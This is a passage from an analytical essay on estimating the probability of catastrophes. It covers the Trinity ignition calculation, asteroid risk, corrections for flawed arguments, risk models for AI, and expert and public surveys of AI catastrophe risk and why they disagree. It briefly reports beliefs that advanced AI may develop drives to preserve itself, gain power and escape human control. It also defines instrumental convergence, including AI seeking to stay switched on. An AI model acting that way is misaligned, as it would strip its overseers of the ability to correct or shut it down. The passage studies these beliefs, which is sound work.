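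The three-in-a-million chance of disaster often attributed to the physicists comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Arthur Compton, who had led part of the bomb project. In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Compton gave no number in his own memoir, published three years earlier. He wrote only that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and was not a matter of probability.

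The surviving calculation supports Bethe's account, because comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a yes or a no and can't produce a probability of three in a million. Any remaining probability had to come from doubt about the calculation. Teller and colleagues acknowledged some doubt in their report, calling for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

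Such doubts were reasonable, even among leading physicists. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert added to the explosion.

### Asteroids

Estimates of the risk from asteroids have a firmer basis. Nobody has recorded an impact that killed a large part of humanity, but astronomers can count asteroids, geologists can count craters, and the laws of motion are the same for large objects as for small ones. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact.

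Astronomers can also calculate the risk from a single asteroid, even though a collision could happen only once. In February 2025 NASA briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Astronomers understood how gravity works but were uncertain about the asteroid's path. Everybody involved knew what evidence would change the estimate, and within days further observations had reduced the chance of a collision almost to zero.

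### Allowing for mistakes in the calculation

A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion is really giving the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In one example, a report estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that its argument contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

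Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The paper uses evidence from other fields to estimate how common mistakes are. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, 1–2% of drug doses involve a dosing error, even though lives depend on getting them right. These rates suggest that a one-in-a-thousand allowance for error is modest, though they don't give the error rate for any particular risk assessment.

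Some published risk estimates are so small that the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the combined probability would be 10^−18, which is 10^22 times higher than 10^−40.

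Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. They reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, the true value can hardly be lower. Conversely, the possibility of a mistake should lower estimates close to 100%. For estimates in between, a small chance of a flaw makes little difference, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

A second independent argument can shrink the doubt, despite the objection that doubt never goes away because any new argument could also be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For particle colliders, the second argument is that cosmic rays with even greater energy have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

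One weakness of the formula is that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this term is generally the hardest to evaluate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would be only about two in a billion. Without a good estimate of this term, the formula can't show how much risk a tiny calculated figure leaves out.

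### Building a risk model for AI

Several groups have tried to build models of this kind for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods, including fault trees and event trees, that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they describe how harm could arise, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

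The assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. A simple chain multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The assessors place the final likelihood in one of nine bands, most of them covering a factor of ten, from above 1 in 10 down to below 1 in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because they think precise probabilities would be misleading for events without precedent.

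Suppose the three steps have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. Multiplying them gives 0.1%. If each probability could be three times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 0.0037% to 2.7%, and the top of that range is more than 700 times the bottom.

Tests can narrow some of these estimates. If testers trying to misuse a system get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for the probability of one step in a chain of events. But a test that fails to reveal a capability doesn't prove that the system lacks it, and no test can measure how a failure would spread through hospitals, banks and governments. Assessors have to use their own judgment to estimate those steps and to choose which chains to include.

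AI also differs from the machines for which engineers developed these methods. An engineer can test a pump or a valve separately and put its failure rate into a fault tree, but a modern AI system doesn't divide into parts like that. It may also cause harm in ways that no one included in the fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

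The possibility of a flawed model therefore matters far more here than it does for an asteroid's path. An assessor might accept the 0.1% if the diagram is complete, but think there is an even chance that it leaves out something important, and put the risk at 5% in that case. The assessor's overall probability would then be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 2.6%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5%, which is the assessor's own degree of belief rather than an output of the model.

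The method doesn't produce a total probability of AI catastrophe. Its summary shows the highest risk level found in any scenario, and when assessors still disagree after discussion, they record the highest estimate that someone can justify. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a danger, but it makes the result deliberately cautious rather than a best estimate. The method is useful mainly because someone who disagrees with the result can trace the disagreement to a specific step.

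Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, focus on the scenarios that a diagram might leave out. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The groups would repeat this many times and publish the results. Keeping the groups separate should make it easier for the underwriters to dismiss a story that is frightening but very unlikely.

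The proposal builds on an existing practice in terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind. The insurers had useful data because they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area. However, the government did not ask them to estimate how likely such an attack was. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both losses and likelihood, and the exercise offers no precedent for estimating likelihood, which is harder.

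Each added detail makes a story easier to picture and its costs easier to calculate, but makes that exact story less likely. The chance of an attack at one street corner at 11 a.m. on one Tuesday is practically zero. Underwriters would need the chance of any attack of that general kind, so they would have to decide which other attacks the story represents. This is the reference class problem again, with imagined cases instead of recorded ones.

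Carpenter and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that this process improves on relying only on past events. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and expect it to cost £10 billion, or an average of £10 million a year. An analyst who would think of only 30% of such scenarios without help misses £7 million of that on average. But this measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, not against real losses. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assumes they average out to zero.

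Real losses would show whether that assumption holds, but as the paper acknowledges, there is no such check for a disaster that hasn't happened. Scenario writers may also favour dramatic or familiar events, and they will fail to imagine some possible disasters. Missing important scenarios would make the estimated total too low, while overestimates in the underwriters' probabilities would make it too high, and nobody can tell which error is larger without real losses to check against.

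## The estimates of AI catastrophe and how far apart they are

No risk model gives a total probability of AI catastrophe, so nearly all published estimates come from asking people what they think. Their answers range from zero to 99.99%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

### The expert panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

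The panel answered under two assumptions about AI progress. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

A median of 10% means only that about half the experts gave 10% or more and about half gave 10% or less. The institute's summary doesn't show how far apart their estimates were, but the panel's earlier forecasts suggest a wide spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in those forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

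The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Another group of experts gave high probabilities for disasters within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The 272 participants included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to the business school MIT Sloan. In late 2025 they judged how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be by late 2030.

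The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming nobody takes new precautions, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to harm at this level from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons. Eighteen of the 24 risks received at least 10%. Even with some practical precautions, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The 24 probabilities can't be added together because the categories overlap. One AI-designed germ, for example, could belong to several.

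This threshold is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet it, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as roughly a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. That description omits that financial losses alone would be enough.

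Saeri and colleagues state in a note that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The 21.5% is therefore the average probability the experts gave, and nobody has tested the panel's calibration. The study also gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which shows how precisely it measured that average, not how widely the experts' opinions ranged. If half the experts had said 0% and the other half 43%, the average would still have been 21.5%.

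The two panels used different thresholds, but they probably also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031 at no more than one in four. Any single event that kills a million people would also meet that threshold. Yet the Delphi panel gave nearly as high a probability to catastrophic harm from just one of its 24 risks. The Delphi study also counts intangible harms and losses that accumulate slowly, which may explain part of the difference.

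### Earlier surveys

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-stage process in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from several threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The answers within each group varied far more than those medians. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that they ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

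A 2023 survey of AI researchers had many more respondents, and 1,321 of them answered the 2022 survey's broad question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, while the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median would also be 5% and their mean would be 16.2%. A journalist could report either number as "what AI researchers think", but neither would represent the people who answered 0% or 60%.

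Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from overlapping text that probably includes the published surveys. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources 18% of the time. People could also agree closely because many of them had read the same estimate.

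### Individual estimates

The best-known estimates come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a dozen, from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Andreessen argues that AI is code that people write and run, with no wants of its own. His estimate of 0% is probably shorthand for a risk too small to bother with, because by the rules of probability no evidence could ever raise a credence of exactly zero. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, whom Grey and Segerie list at below 0.01%, has argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He holds that humans got that desire from evolution, and that engineers can give AI other goals and build in safeguards. Axios quotes a vaguer comparison from him, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

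Other sceptics give reasons but no number. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but doubts this shows that it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human direction. He compares a system that could do these things to a living cell, which chemists still can't assemble even though they can make many of its parts. If Klainerman is right, a runaway increase in machine intelligence is unlikely for now. But his argument has little bearing on the danger that people use AI to make weapons, because that requires no new scientific framework.

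At the other extreme, Yampolskiy argues that nobody has shown how to control something much more intelligent than people, and that any method of control would have to work forever without a single fatal mistake. Much of his estimate depends on the word "forever", since a risk of only 1% a year adds up to 99% after about 460 years. Sources variously give his estimate as 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. Humanity's chance of survival is a hundred times higher at 99% than at 99.99%.

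Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate Grey and Segerie list as above 95%, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that developers can't choose what goals AI systems acquire in training, and that people won't get a second try if somebody builds a superintelligent system and it turns against them.

Many prominent people give estimates between these extremes, but often not for extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance that AI turns out "catastrophic" at 20%. Most people could survive either outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both estimates.

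One person can also have several estimates. Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano at 46%, his estimate of the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most people die in that period at 20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while Axios lists him at 10–20%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own view, and that he lowers it because people he respects think the risk is smaller.

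Lists like these are not representative samples of expert opinion, because people become known for their estimates when the numbers are striking or when they run an AI company. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% has little reason to announce it.

### Different thresholds and dates

The table sets some of these estimates side by side. Two rows can be compared directly only if the middle three columns match.

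| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | No new precautions | Mean 21.5% |
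| Harvard audience before a talk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Development largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
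| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date | None | 10–25% |

No single ratio can convert everyone's estimates from one threshold of catastrophe to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Moving to this lower threshold multiplied the sceptics' median by about eight, but the worried group's by only 1.6.

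Differing dates cause a similar problem. At a constant rate, the Delphi panel's 21.5% over five years would grow to about 97% by 2100, but few of the experts would probably accept that number, because people expect the risk to change over time. Someone who held all three of the medians for rapid progress would put the risk at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. Perhaps the forecasters think that a civilisation that survives the arrival of very capable AI will have learned to manage it.

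When an estimate has no date, a reader can't tell whether it covers this decade or the next thousand years. Many respondents may assume about a century. In the 2023 survey, the mean for the version of the question that specified the next 100 years was 14.4%, according to Grey and Segerie, slightly below the 16.2% for the version without a date.

### Question wording

The 2023 survey again asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The lower figure comes from the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That format may lower the answers because respondents also have to think about good outcomes, and raising the probability of one outcome means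 lowering another.

The answer options in a survey can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their answer towards it, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The Harvard survey offered seven bands, and only the lowest was below 5%. When AI researchers could write any number in 2023, about half answered 5% or less. Harvard respondents with no firm opinion might reasonably have seen the middle band, 40–60%, as the moderate choice.

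Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" It answers the question in its title by saying that the survey "suggests not". This is useful evidence about what researchers think about most, but it doesn't conflict with a median estimate of 5%. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

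### Who answers

Estimates can differ several-fold depending on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups to assume that AI reaches human level and to divide 100% among five outcomes. People at two conferences, on the theory of AI and on general AI, gave 18% and 24% to "existential catastrophe". Members of a Greek AI association gave 6%, and a group of the field's 100 most cited authors gave 8%. All four groups could be called experts, and it is not obvious which to believe. The first two had probably thought more about the question, but they may have gone to those conferences because they already found it important.

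Even a survey sent to the right people can be biased, because most of them don't reply. Only about 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 did. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey, and 200 of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 30% of those 200 reply, but only 15% of the other 800, the survey will get 60 replies from worried researchers and 120 from the rest. A third of the replies will put the risk at 10% or more, although only a fifth of the researchers do. The bias could equally go the other way, if worried researchers think surveys are a waste of time.

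The Harvard audience in March 2026 was an extreme case of self-selection, since they had come to hear Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, explain why superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour.

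That makes the change look bigger than it was, because most people gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered theirs, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten who called themselves experts did, and two lowered theirs. The experts may have heard all the arguments before, so another hour of them gave little reason to change. Newcomers' estimates evidently depend a good deal on whom they have listened to most recently.

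### What people assume will happen first

Some of the highest estimates assume that developers go ahead as fast as they can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic analysis of competition between AI companies, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That estimate assumes full-speed development through the period when AI begins to improve very quickly. The paper also tries 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. It treats this as a cautious lower figure because Samotsvety's estimate didn't assume full-speed development.

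People can agree about how dangerous AI would be at a given rate of progress and still give different totals. Suppose two people both accept the 2026 panel's medians for 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity treat these as the only possibilities. One thinks rapid progress is 90% likely, so that person's total is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. The other thinks it is 10% likely and arrives at 2.8%. Their totals differ by a factor of about three only because they disagree about how quickly the technology will improve.

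### Disagreement that remains

The 2022 tournament asked everyone for the probability of the same outcome by the same date, and the answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Since the question was the same, much of the spread must come from differences in what people believe about AI.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports a survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students whose answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain power.

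Neither cluster dominated. About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge. Respondents also rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

The clusters are also less distinct than they sound. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could sensibly hold both views if they think the usual estimates are too high but that even a 1% risk would be worth working on.

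Field found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it, so their doubts may be the reason they know less. In the Harvard survey, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge produces worry.

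Field's results are also uncertain because only about 10% of the people he emailed replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came through a fellowship in Cambridge that Field was affiliated with. The survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common they are.

Few people in the tournament changed their minds by much, despite months of discussion and rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. This suggests that the disagreement did not come mainly from not having heard the other side's arguments. The institute then tried a more intensive approach with its 22 participants in 2023. Each side had to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger issue. The participants concentrated on questions that events would settle by 2030.

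Neither side moved much towards the other. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. So even after spending weeks finding out exactly where they disagreed, the participants didn't expect the next few years to settle the matter. But these 22 people were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and two typical experts would probably start much closer together.

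In their written reasons, the optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to frighten governments into requiring protection before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. That is a belief about politics, so an expert on how AI systems work may have no special insight into it.

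The two sides in the 2023 project disagreed much less about the distant future. When asked about a broader range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could eventually do terrible damage but was very unlikely to end humanity this century.

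## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe deserves any weight

In the 2022 tournament, informed people gave answers from 0% to about 75% to the same question about extinction. One response is to give such numbers no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend a version of this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving a probability from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgement, and they think all of these fail for human extinction from AI. They also think the estimates are probably too high.

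Narayanan and Kapoor object that today's forecasts of AI extinction are too poor to justify restricting what people may do. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, and they allow that the forecasts could in theory become reliable. Their objection differs from von Mises's view that single events have no probability, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of such probabilities. A good reply therefore has to show that the forecasts are good enough to justify restrictions or that governments need them anyway.

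### Past cases and theories

Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of car accident risk might change by 20% depending on which records it uses, but would still be accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate from past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, says a forecaster could still have compared a Greek exit to past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

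Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has much less precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main unknowns.

They accept that this is a difference of degree, so the lack of a good reference class can't settle the matter alone. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replies with the example of nuclear war. She cites the nuclear analyst James Acton's view that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons is about as hard as forecasting the 2024 US election from results before 1804. Few people would want a government to ignore its advisers' estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But there have been at least one war and several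 close calls involving nuclear weapons, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI.

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten takes AI as the hard case and argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He says people find that absurd because they do know some things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

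The 50% is doubtful because it depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. A person who divided the future into extinction, survival in a worse world and survival in a better one could claim the same ignorance and give extinction a probability of one third. Alexander's walnut example is stronger, because even a poor reference class gives a starting point, but nobody knows how far to move from it. Someone who starts at one in a million for an ordinary technology would reach 0.01% if they thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous, or 10% if they thought it was a hundred thousand times as dangerous.

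A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability, as it largely does for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. The closest thing to a theory for AI has been the assumption that a machine needs about as many computations as a human brain to match it. That assumption is shaky, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

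People can still break the question into steps and guess the probability of each. One commenter on the essay gave 95% to AI reaching human level, 65% to powerful AI agents arriving before anyone finds an easy way to align them, 20% to alignment then failing, 50% to such agents being able to take over, and 15% to well-behaved AI failing to stop them. Multiplied together, these give about 1%. Raising the 20% and the 15% to 50% each would give nearly 8%, and there is no theory for judging which guesses are better.

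An estimate of catastrophe depends as much on how its steps are related as on the probability guessed for each step. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has several layers of protection. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate, someone with no view about them should give catastrophe a higher probability than first appears. For example, if four layers each have an even chance of failing independently, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If each failure instead raises the next layer's chance of failing to 80%, the chance that all four fail is about 26%.

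### What a number adds to an opinion

Without a record or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections or the weather. He still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion, because words are too vague. For example, "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the second would mean breaking known laws of physics.

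Vague words about probability have done damage. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion, a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the report to President Kennedy described the chance only as "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy thought it meant they were favourable, and the invasion failed.

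Giving a number doesn't always prevent such misunderstandings. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. But because Khan gave a number, other people could at least see how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

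Alexander also compares reporting that Yoshua Bengio puts the risk at 20% with reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither report is an argument, but Alexander is right that a listener learns from each that knowledgeable people have found some arguments convincing. The climatologists' belief deserves far more deference, though, because they largely agree with each other and have temperature records that anyone can check. Bengio's number states his opinion exactly, but a sceptic also needs to know his reasons.

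### Whether a record could expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of extinction risk. Someone who predicts elections well, they say, would get no extra credit for announcing that aliens will land next year. Extinction forecasts also take too long to check. The 2022 tournament tried to get around the delay by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts, but that works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The 2022 medians are now public, so future participants could copy them.

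Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no track record could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under this score, F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better average. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need to make about a trillion.

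These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions, which hides the tiny difference in skill. They also give identical answers to the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%.

A better test would give both forecasters the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%. If the true probability is 0.5%, F says 0.5% and G says 1%. F then scores 0.005 better than G if the event doesn't happen and 0.69 worse if it does. Weighting these differences by 99.5% and 0.5% gives F an average gain of about 0.0015. Over all true probabilities from 0 to 1%, F's average gain is 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

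After n questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025 × n, and the standard deviation of that lead is 0.05 × √n. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. That gives √n = 1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025, or about 33, so n is about 1,100. This is an approximation because only five or six of the events would happen. A closer calculation gives about 1,400.

| Questions that F and G answer | Forecasts each must make for F to have a 95% chance of being ahead |
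|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | About 2 billion |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | About 110,000 |
| The same questions, true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 |

The figure in the first row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they estimated only the order of magnitude and left out constant factors. For the questions in the last row, the Brier score would also need roughly 1,000 forecasts instead of a trillion.

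Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and the true probability of each is one in a million, the forecaster will almost certainly see none of them happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. This is the rule of three again, and a reader can apply it without a second forecaster or knowledge of the true probabilities.

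A test can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in principle, but forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way because nobody has a thousand independent questions that resemble it and have known answers. A test on other rare events, such as coups or the sudden failure of large banks, would show whether someone tends to exaggerate small risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate this one. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have special reasons to overestimate the danger from AI, and someone who judges the risk of bank failures accurately could still overestimate it.

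### How forecasters have done

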